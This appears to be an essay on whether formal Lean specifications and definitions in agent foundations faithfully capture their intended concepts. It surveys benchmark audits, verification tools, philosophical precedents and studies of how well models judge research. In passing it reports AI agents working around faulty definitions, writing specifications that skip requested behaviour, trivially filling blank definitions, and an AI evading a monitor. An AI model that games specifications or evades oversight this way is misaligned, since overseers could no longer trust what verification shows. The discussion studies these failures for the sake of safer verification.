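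In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran AI agents on all 161 CLEVER problems and concluded that 80 of the reference specifications were wrong. The main verdicts came from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, whose work the researchers inspected. Agents built on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 found nearly all the same faults. The CLEVER team then reviewed each finding and accepted them all. The team saw the arguments before deciding, so the review was not blind, but a counterexample to a specification is usually easy to check.

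Mistakes in writing Lean accounted for 48 of the 80 faulty references. Fifteen used "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was needed. For example, a specification might be meant to say that if a list is not empty, the function returns its largest number. Written with "and", it requires every list to be non-empty, so no program can satisfy it. Another 12 references had misplaced brackets or similar grouping errors. Most of the remaining faults were misreadings of the English.

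Proving a program correct often failed to expose these faults. The Claude agents wrote programs and proved that they met 34 of the faulty specifications, which was possible because a specification that requires too little is easy to satisfy. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) warns of a related risk: an agent that writes its own specification can restrict the inputs to an easy case and leave out the requested behavior.

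In 13 more problems the reference was sound, but the English could reasonably be read another way, often for inputs at the edge of the allowed range. Asking Claude for every reasonable reading helped little. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 matched a reference. Over all its attempts, Claude wrote seemingly valid specifications for 159 of the 161 problems but could prove a match with the reference for only 67. The figure of 159 relies largely on the agents' own judgment, but CLEVER's scoring clearly rejected many good answers.

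The scoring could also accept worthless specifications. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, so two that no program can satisfy count as equivalent even when they have nothing else in common. This happened on two of the faulty problems. Two definitions of a trustworthy agent that both exclude every agent would be equivalent for the same reason.

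Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each one. *VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, combines proofs with tests on examples, so it can also assess a specification when no proof is found either way. An example can show that a specification gives the wrong answer only if someone already knows the right one.

### What experts found in larger projects

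In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had AI agents prove Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so that the agents could not invent a definition that would make the theorem trivially true. The agents followed a textbook proof and finished in nine active days, producing about 5,000 lines of code.

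One of the two researchers, an expert in Lean, then spent a week reviewing the code. The agents had written 62 definitions, and the reviewer considered only one well made. Another had a name that mentioned cohomology and filtered colimits, although it was equivalent to a standard Mathlib definition that involves neither. Over the next two weeks the agents made most of the specific changes the reviewer asked for, but their definitions did not noticeably improve.

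These definitions did not make the theorem unfaithful, since its statement uses none of them. The reviewer's complaints were mostly about whether others could reuse the code. But if the theorem had been about something Mathlib doesn't define, the agents might have had to write the definitions used in its statement too, and the reviewer would have had to check each of them for faithfulness. This was one project, using models from spring 2026.

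*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a case in which agents were formalizing a logic textbook and one definition lacked a necessary condition. An agent working on a later theorem repeatedly failed to finish the proof and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents in this position tended to work around the problem instead of fixing it, so later statements became unfaithful too. A human expert had to trace the problem back to the definition. The same thing could easily happen with a provability predicate, on which most of a library about modal agents would depend.

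*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) presents a way for researchers to formalize their papers without knowing Lean. By July 2026, AI agents had fully formalized 20 papers in economics and computation, 14 of them by Garg, and the library had grown to almost a million lines. For each paper, the agents collect the definitions and theorem statements in one short file, so a person can check that file and skip the proofs.

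An AI model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another model compares the result with the original. This is a sensible check, because a condition missing from the Lean code should also be missing from the back-translation. But at that stage, agents of the same kind as those that wrote the code did all the checking, and Garg acknowledges that they may make the same mistakes.

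People are then supposed to compare the two versions on a dashboard that records their verdicts, but Garg reports that they had made little use of it. Most of the library's claims to faithfulness therefore depend on AI judges. Human checking is also hard to organize because the author of a paper knows what its theorems mean but may not be able to read the code. Garg, for example, could not easily tell whether the library correctly defined Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options.

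Another example is a theorem that a certain error is convex. Its Lean statement uses the library's own definition of convexity, so a reader can see the word "convex" in both versions and still not know what the Lean version means. In a separate library by Bei and colleagues, also called *EconCSLib* (2026), human experts write the main definitions and statements, and AI models help with the proofs, according to Garg. This approach is slower and requires people who know both Lean and the subject, but it should give readers more reason to trust the definitions. Such people are probably even harder to find in agent foundations, which is a much smaller field.

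### Theorems that prove less than their names suggest

*formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, records 804 results and what each one leaves out. It marks a few as "reduced cores", which prove less than the results they are named after. The summary at the top counts 19 reduced cores, but the limitations section lists 20, which is the number needed for the library's totals to add up to 804.

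Six reduced cores prove special cases. The other 14 assume something that the real theorem would have to establish, and in 11 of these the assumption includes the textbook conclusion itself. In Lean, an author can do this by putting the assumption inside a structure, a bundle of data and conditions. Here is a simple version about successors:

```
structure Successor (Action : Type) (Safe : Action → Prop) where
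  takes  : Action → Prop
  vetted : ∀ b, takes b → Safe b

theorem successor_is_safe {Action : Type} {Safe : Action → Prop}
    (s : Successor Action Safe) (b : Action) (h : s.takes b) : Safe b :=
  s.vetted b h
```

The theorem states that every action a successor takes is safe. The condition `vetted` already requires this, so the proof only restates it. A reader who sees the theorem without the structure might think it solves the problem of trusting a successor.

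An axiom audit does not detect this. It runs `#print axioms` on each important theorem and compares the result with a list of approved axioms. The finance library does this automatically, and its build fails if any audited theorem depends on `sorry` or an unapproved axiom. But `vetted` is a hypothesis, not an axiom, and the theorem above depends on no axioms. Proving that the structure is nonempty doesn't help either, because a successor that never acts satisfies it.

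Assuming part of a result can be reasonable. For example, Bailitis's proof of Löb's theorem in Coq assumed the derivability conditions and stated them openly. The finance library's labels also show readers what has been assumed. They depend on the library's maintainers to notice and report what is missing, since no tool can compare a theorem with what readers expect from its name.

### Comparing a proof with an approved statement

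AI agents can produce far more code than anyone wants to read, so several projects separate a short statement from the long proof. *Comparator*, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, works as follows:

1. Someone the reader trusts writes a "challenge" file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The author of the proof supplies a "solution" file, which states the same theorem and proves it.
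3. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, so that the solution can't tamper with the challenge, and exports the results.
4. It checks that the two statements are the same, along with every definition they depend on.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel.

Step 4 prevents an author from changing the meaning of a word. A solution that redefined "prime" to make a theorem easier would fail, even if the theorem looked the same. This guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy, and nobody has already run the solution on the same machine, because running it could have altered the challenge.

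Comparator cannot check whether the challenge itself is right. If the challenge contained the `Successor` structure above, the one-line proof would pass every step. The finance library's own challenge file also requires a proof that the theorem's hypothesis can be satisfied. This rules out a vacuous theorem but not one that assumes its conclusion.

A challenge can also leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, which is much riskier. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge to find a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the proof would be trivial. Similarly, if someone left "trustworthy" blank in "every trustworthy agent is safe", a solver could prove the statement trivially by defining "trustworthy" as "safe", or by defining it so that no agent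 qualified. Comparator's developers therefore require another check, possibly by a person, for these challenges.

Palomar, a public registry of Lean results, uses Comparator and limits the challenge file to 1,000 lines. The file may import definitions only from Lean, Mathlib and two other libraries, and the registry prominently flags any use of the latter two. These rules help readers see what they must trust. The registry's documentation warns that passing the check does not establish that a statement is faithful to its source.

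*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a separate label to record that somebody has checked faithfulness. The software marks a theorem "formalized" if its file compiles without `sorry`, and "verified" if it also passes a comparison of statements and an axiom audit. Only a mathematician can mark it "audited". The software removes that mark if anyone later changes the source statement, the Lean code or any project file the code imports, so that an old approval doesn't cover a new definition. The approval can still be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues found that careful reviewers often disagree.

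### Human plans and AI-written definitions in Tau Ceti

*Tau Ceti* is a Lean library in which AI agents write all the mathematics. People write and review roadmaps, mostly in ordinary language, that set out what the library should contain. Other AI agents use rubrics written by people to check the code for unfaithful statements, vacuous statements, and difficulties that an author has moved elsewhere instead of solving. Automatic checks also cover the axioms.

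The roadmaps let people control what the agents try to formalize. But people do not routinely review the code, so even a good roadmap cannot guarantee that a definition matches it. The project's organizers call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". They expect trust to come later, as agents prove more theorems about each definition and connect it to other parts of mathematics.

Testing a definition by proving known theorems about it can work well in established mathematics, where a wrong definition of a group or an integral would soon conflict with well-known theorems. It is a weaker safeguard in agent foundations, which has far fewer known theorems to try. It also works only if agents treat a failed proof as possible evidence against the definition, which the agents formalizing the logic textbook often did not do.

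### Why new definitions are harder to check

Ilin and Nugent could state their theorem in a few lines because Mathlib already had the terms they needed. For a theorem about bounded agents, the short file would also need definitions like the ten that Duclaux and colleagues list, which build on *Foundation*. Palomar's current rules don't allow a challenge file to import *Foundation*, so its author would have to restate the definitions it needs within the 1,000-line limit.

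New definitions also lack the long record of use that many of Mathlib's definitions have. An AI judge may have seen a standard theorem many times in training, but it has to work out an unfamiliar definition from the text. Two reviewers can also reasonably fill a gap in an informal paper in different ways, as happened with 13 of the CLEVER problems.

A formalizer can still test new definitions against results that the source makes clear, but not every such test will reveal a mistake. If Duclaux and colleagues had mistakenly named programs by ordinary numerals, trying to prove that DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot would have exposed the error, but checking DupocBot's match against CupodBot would not have.

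## Judging whether a definition captures the concept

A reader can check Lean code for faithfulness by comparing it with the paper, but to judge whether the paper's definition of trust captures trust, they have only examples, arguments and their own grasp of the word. Logicians faced the same problem in the twentieth century with "computable" and "valid", and they persuaded nearly everyone that their definitions captured those concepts. Their methods suggest tests for the definitions in agent foundations.

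### Why a proof cannot settle the question

Suppose a Lean file contains proofs of some theorems about `Trustworthy`. If someone changes that name to `Purple` throughout the file, the kernel still accepts every proof, because the proofs depend on the definition and not on what people mean by the word.

To prove that `Trustworthy` matches the ordinary concept, someone would first have to express that concept in Lean, perhaps as `OrdinaryTrust`. Lean could then check a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. But the proof wouldn't show that `OrdinaryTrust` captures the ordinary concept, and adding a third definition would leave the same problem. Even with a stronger theory or a larger library, a person eventually has to judge whether a formal definition matches the informal concept.

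Proofs can still help in judging a definition. If Lean has checked a proof that nothing satisfies a definition of trustworthiness, someone who thinks that at least one colleague is trustworthy can reject the definition. This argument also relies on the belief about the colleague, which comes from experience and which Lean has not checked.

### Carnap on replacing vague concepts

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he required the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most uses. It should also have exact rules of use and be fruitful, meaning that it leads to many general laws or theorems. It should be as simple as these other requirements allow.

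An explication doesn't have to closely match the concept it replaces. Carnap's example is the word "fish", which once covered whales and seals because they live in water. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them. The remaining animals have much more in common, so zoologists can make more general statements about them. Carnap concluded that an explication is more or less satisfactory, and that it makes little sense to call one right or wrong, because the old concept was too vague to determine a correct answer.

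By this standard, the logical induction criterion is a good explication of reasoning under limited time. It is exact, and its single condition implies ten properties that people had wanted separately.

P. F. Strawson objected that explication can change the subject. A person puzzled by an everyday concept may get no help from a different concept, however well it serves science. The objection has more force for safety than for zoology, where no longer counting whales as fish harmed nobody. A definition of "safe" that left out one kind of deception to get better theorems could mislead people about the systems they were worried about.

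### Turing's analysis of computation

David Hilbert asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any given formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no such procedure exists. Someone who found one could present it without defining "procedure", but Turing's claim covers every possible procedure, so it needs a definition that leaves none out.

Alonzo Church had already proposed one, based on a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. Kurt Gödel found the proposal unconvincing. Turing instead analyzed what a person does when calculating by fixed rules with pencil and paper:

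1. The person writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. A single row of squares is enough.
2. There are finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
3. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Most people have to count to see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
4. The person has finitely many relevant states of mind, for much the same reason as with symbols.
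5. The current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step, which alters a limited number of squares and moves the person's attention a limited distance.

A simple machine can carry out any step of this kind, so it can compute whatever the person can. The argument isn't a formal proof, but each premise is a plain claim about people, and a doubter can say which one they reject. Gödel accepted Turing's account.

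Turing listed three kinds of support for the definition: direct appeals to intuition, a proof that it agrees with another definition, and examples of large classes of numbers that the machines can compute. In an appendix, Turing sketched a proof that the machines compute the same functions as Church's lambda calculus. Stephen Kleene had shown that these are also the functions definable by a system of equations due to Gödel and Jacques Herbrand, so three very different approaches led to the same class of functions.

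That agreement is strong evidence, but it wouldn't have been enough without Turing's analysis, because two equivalent definitions can leave out the same things. The primitive recursive functions are an example. They include addition, multiplication, powers and nearly every function in ordinary number theory. They also have a second natural definition, as the functions computed by programs in which every loop runs a number of times fixed before it starts. The two definitions are provably equivalent, but both are too narrow to define computability. In the 1920s Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that anyone with enough patience can calculate by rule, but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

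### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Georg Kreisel, who had given the first answer to Henkin's question about provability, showed how a formal theorem can establish more than its formal statement. His argument, in *Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs* (1967), concerns logical validity.

Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true whatever its terms refer to and whatever things there are. For example, "if there is someone whom everyone admires, then everyone admires someone" is valid. The converse is not, since two people might each admire only themselves. Logic textbooks define validity as truth in every structure whose objects form a set. But the collection of all sets is too large to be a set, so perhaps some sentence is true in every such structure and false of the universe of sets as a whole. The textbook definition would count that sentence as valid, although informally it isn't.

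Kreisel removed the doubt for first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over objects but not over properties:

1. If a sentence has a proof in the standard system of rules, it is informally valid, because each rule plainly preserves truth.
2. If a sentence is informally valid, it is true in every set-sized structure, because those are some of the structures there are.
3. If a sentence is true in every set-sized structure, it has a proof in the standard system. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

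The three steps form a circle, so provability, informal validity and the textbook definition pick out the same sentences. Step 3 is a theorem, while steps 1 and 2 are judgments about an informal concept. Those judgments are far easier to accept than the claim that the textbook definition is exactly right.

It doesn't work in second-order logic, which also allows statements about "every property". No computable system of rules for that logic proves all the sentences that are true in every set-sized structure, so step 3 has no counterpart.

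Nobody has a squeezing argument for trustworthiness. One could start with a narrow definition, on which an agent acts only after proving from true axioms that the action is harmless, and a wide one, on which an agent never does harm. Even if we accept that everything meeting the narrow definition is trustworthy and that everything trustworthy meets the wide one, the argument still needs a theorem that everything meeting the wide definition also meets the narrow one. But nearly all the cases people care about meet only the wide definition. A rock never does harm and proves nothing, and a careful nurse who has never hurt a patient doesn't work from proofs either.

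Even a successful squeezing argument determines only which things a concept applies to. That is enough for validity, but it can be too little for an agent that reasons about its own proofs. For example, Feferman's predicate is true of exactly the sentences provable in PA, yet PA proves the consistency statement written with that predicate.

### Five tests for a reviewer

The simplest test a reviewer can draw from these precedents is to try the definition on **clear positive and negative cases**. *Understanding Trust* by Demski and colleagues counts one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. A patient who trusts a surgeon may still choose to make the surgeon's hands steadier, given a free and harmless way to do it, but under this definition that patient doesn't trust the surgeon. A burglar would leave a sleepy guard as he is, and so counts as trusting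 him. The definition fails this test as an account of trust, but it does much better as an account of when an agent leaves another alone, which is what the theorems use it for.

Another test is whether there is **a proof that something satisfies the definition**. The logical induction criterion passes, because Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets it. A reviewer should also check whether the example is trivial. A successor that never acts satisfies many safety definitions, but this shows only that they aren't contradictory. The logical inductor is a better example because it learns from the theorems it sees, though it is so slow that the proof leaves open whether any practical reasoner could come close to meeting the criterion. An example that fails is also useful, because it shows that the definition excludes something. A market that forever prices φ at 20 cents and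 ψ at 30 cents, although "φ or ψ" is a theorem, isn't a logical inductor.

**Proofs that independent definitions were equivalent** gave Turing's account of computation much of its authority. Definitions of "agent" fail this test badly. Lu's definition of a self-revising agent includes a pocket calculator, while the definition of a modal agent excludes CliqueBot and that of a tiling agent excludes every AI agent built on a language model. These definitions were written for different problems and nobody claimed they would agree, but Church, Gödel and Turing weren't trying to agree either. If there were a single concept of an agent, as there was of computation, we might expect definitions made for different purposes to have converged somewhat by now. The lack of convergence is weak evidence against a single concept, since the field is small and young.

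The test of **stability under small changes of encoding** has to allow for conventions. A Turing machine can compute the same functions whatever its alphabet or number of tapes, but how fast it can compute depends on notation. Factoring a number by trial division takes polynomial time if the number is written as a row of strokes, because running time is measured against the length of the input, which is then much longer. Complexity theorists rule out such notation in advance and lose nothing by it. DupocBot's cooperation with itself similarly survives a change of programming language but not a change to stroke-like numerals, so it passes the test if one accepts the same convention. The proof about DupocBot and CupodBot relies on much finer choices about how sentences name programs, and the test has no clear result there yet.

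Finally, a definition of something real should yield **predictions about real systems**. Computability theory predicts that nobody will ever write a program that correctly decides, for every program, whether it halts. Logical induction fails this test because no finite record of a reasoner's answers could count against it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of questions called ACCoRD that could supply such a record for AI models. One copy of a model gives the probability of A and another copy gives the probability of "A and B", which shouldn't be higher. The index uses 567 such consistency constraints that people have checked. But a logical inductor may break any of them on any given day, and one of the examples in the 2016 paper does so on day 17. A version of the criterion that limited how many such mistakes a reasoner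 may make, and by when, might pass.

A definition can pass most of these tests and still be wrong. Before Ackermann, a reviewer testing primitive recursion as a definition of computability could have found clear cases, shown that many functions satisfy it, proved two definitions equivalent and changed the encoding without trouble. The reviewer would still have missed the computable function that is not primitive recursive, because nobody had thought of it.

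### What the definitions are for

How much a failed test matters depends on what people want from the definition. Some hope that agent foundations will supply a formal specification of good reasoning, including about philosophy, so that people can verify whether a program meets it. The best argument for seeking such a specification is that people may come to depend on AI systems for conclusions they cannot check themselves. With a specification of sound reasoning, they could check the process instead. This use requires the specification to match the intended concept closely, because any program that exploited a gap between the two would still pass verification.

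Others in the field reply that the aim is understanding and that verification is at most a side benefit. They compare AI developers to people who want to build a space rocket before anyone has worked out calculus or orbital mechanics. Such people need the theory to know what they are doing, whether or not they ever prove that the rocket works. Small early decisions can also cause lasting problems. In the 1970s the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and attackers have exploited the resulting errors for decades.

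On this view, a definition can be useful even if no real system satisfies it, as a frictionless plane is in mechanics. This is the more plausible account of what the existing theorems offer. Nobody could certify a language model with the tiling theorems, but someone who knows the Löbian obstacle will be suspicious of a design in which a system approves its successor because the successor checks its own proofs. The weakness of this view is that people can feel they understand something when they don't, and they may need measurements to learn how much the omitted details matter, as engineers did with friction.

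In a LessWrong post, Alex Altair describes agent foundations as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It isn't pure mathematics because it is about something in the world, and it isn't ordinary science because Altair finds it hard to see how an experiment would help. The powerful agents it studies don't exist yet, and Altair thinks existing models don't show the phenomenon. Altair argues that people already know the laws underlying AI, such as the mathematics of computation, and need to work out what follows from them, whereas in chemistry everyday experience is too limited to reveal what matter is made of.

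Altair's main precedent is computation. People designed programming languages that could express any computation before they had machines to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. Altair doubts that Turing used experiments to settle any difficulty in the 1936 paper. That seems right, but Turing wrote the paper to answer a question Hilbert had posed, which doesn't fit Altair's suggestion that he was trying to help people build better computers.

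One commenter on the post objects that agent foundations researchers have plenty to experiment on, since humans are generally intelligent and act as agents some of the time, and current AI models are cheap to test. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, the commenter sees no reason to expect it to be right about a more powerful system. The commenter also suspects that computation is a special case, because many intuitive ideas have no neat formal counterpart, and adds that people remember the successes and forget the elegant theories that never applied to anything. Another commenter answers that most experiments fail too, and that thought alone contributed a great deal to relativity, information theory and the study of computation.

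The historical cases favor the critic on one point, since in both of them researchers could check their ideas against something measured or familiar. Altair mentions that nuclear physicists got their first detonations mostly right at the first attempt, but by then they had spent years measuring how nuclei absorb and release neutrons, and had run a reactor since 1942. Turing needed no laboratory, but he was analyzing a person doing sums, which every reader had seen and could check each premise against. Agent foundations has no equally familiar example of an agent that builds its own successor. Altair may still be right that the concepts have to come first, but researchers can then compare them with people and language models soon afterwards. A theory that fits neither should at least explain why it would fit something more capable.

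In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) discusses how people and machines can divide work. With a theorem such as Fermat's Last Theorem, people can leave the long proof to Lean and check only the short statement and what it depends on. Miranda thinks people could use this approach to oversee AI systems that write arguments faster than anyone can read them. People would still have to decide whether the question is the right one, a task Miranda thinks "we may not be able to outsource", though Miranda admits not knowing whether machines could learn it.

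The proposal is convincing for Fermat's theorem, where everyone agrees on what the terms mean. Miranda extends it much further and sees no reason in principle why people couldn't formalize feelings and relationships, even love. If so, love and trust would each have many formal definitions, and someone would have to pick one. A short file makes it easier to see which definition was picked, but it doesn't help anyone pick the right one.

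### How well people and AI models judge research

If people are to choose the definitions, it matters how reliable their judgment is and whether AI models could help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence by testing whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

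To check how reliable the scores were, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

| Preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
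| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

The final test included only pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. The 77% figure is an estimate that combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so this was barely better than chance. Most other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models of the time on general tests of AI agents.

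The comparison makes people look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model answered alone. Without discussion, the researchers hardly agreed with one another either. The test also leaves out the pairs that people found hard, but a reviewer can't skip a new definition because the case is unclear.

Some of the models' errors arose because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A similar bias could affect the review of definitions. A model asked for a definition of trust might favor one that sounds like an answer because it has the right name and vocabulary over one that handles the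 burglar case correctly.

Models do far better when they get feedback from experiments. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight research problems, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing for its experiments. It evidently chose its experiments well, but it also got a number to learn from after each one, and proposing a definition of trust produces no such number.

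TASTE is only a proxy for judging definitions, because all its proposals were for empirical work, such as testing whether an AI system inside a monitoring setup can learn enough to evade it. The researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success, and a project can score well on all three even if its central definition is poor. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and experiments could eventually settle many of those. Another 21% came from weighing a proposal's merits differently, and 17% came from someone misreading the proposal. Arguments about definitions probably most resemble the disagreements over merits, which neither an experiment nor a second reading is likely to settle.

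*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It covers questions that have no accepted method of resolution, such as "Does formalization X faithfully represent intuitive concept Y?" Experts rate objections to a stated position instead of answering the question themselves. Philosophers who disagree about a moral theory, for example, often agree on which objections to it are serious.

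One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this objection at or near zero, because the premise only reports a belief. They gave almost full marks to the objection that the second premise is a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the first objection 0.9 out of 1.

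Readers of agent foundations constantly have to distinguish reporting a belief from assuming that all such beliefs are true. The report corresponds to □φ, and the assumption corresponds to □φ → φ, the step that Löb's theorem restricts. A reviewer who confused them would misjudge most definitions that involve provability.

Another position in the dataset is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because voters can be honest without having to think strategically. The objection is that a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C does best to vote for A alone if C has no chance. No formal rule of honesty forbids that, but most people wouldn't call it an honest expression of approval. Four experts judged the objection correct or very nearly so. They rated its strength from 0.55 to 0.94 and gave it overall ratings between 0.27 and 0.35.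 They agreed closely that the formal property differs from the ordinary idea of honesty, but less closely on how much this weakens the position.

Models have improved at this kind of judgment. By August 2026 the dataset contained 1,461 arguments, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the wider index that includes the dataset, 73.6 out of a realistic maximum of about 91. The maximum is below 100 mainly because the experts' ratings vary. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach the limit on the rated arguments within about a year.

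These results suggest that a reviewer should collect objections to a definition and rate them before judging the definition as a whole. They don't measure how often reviewers would think of the decisive objection themselves. Researchers could test that directly by using definitions with known faults. They could give logicians and AI models Rosser's provability formula, DIMCID's condition for preempting exploitation and a few sound definitions, all with their names removed, and count how many of the faults each reviewer found.
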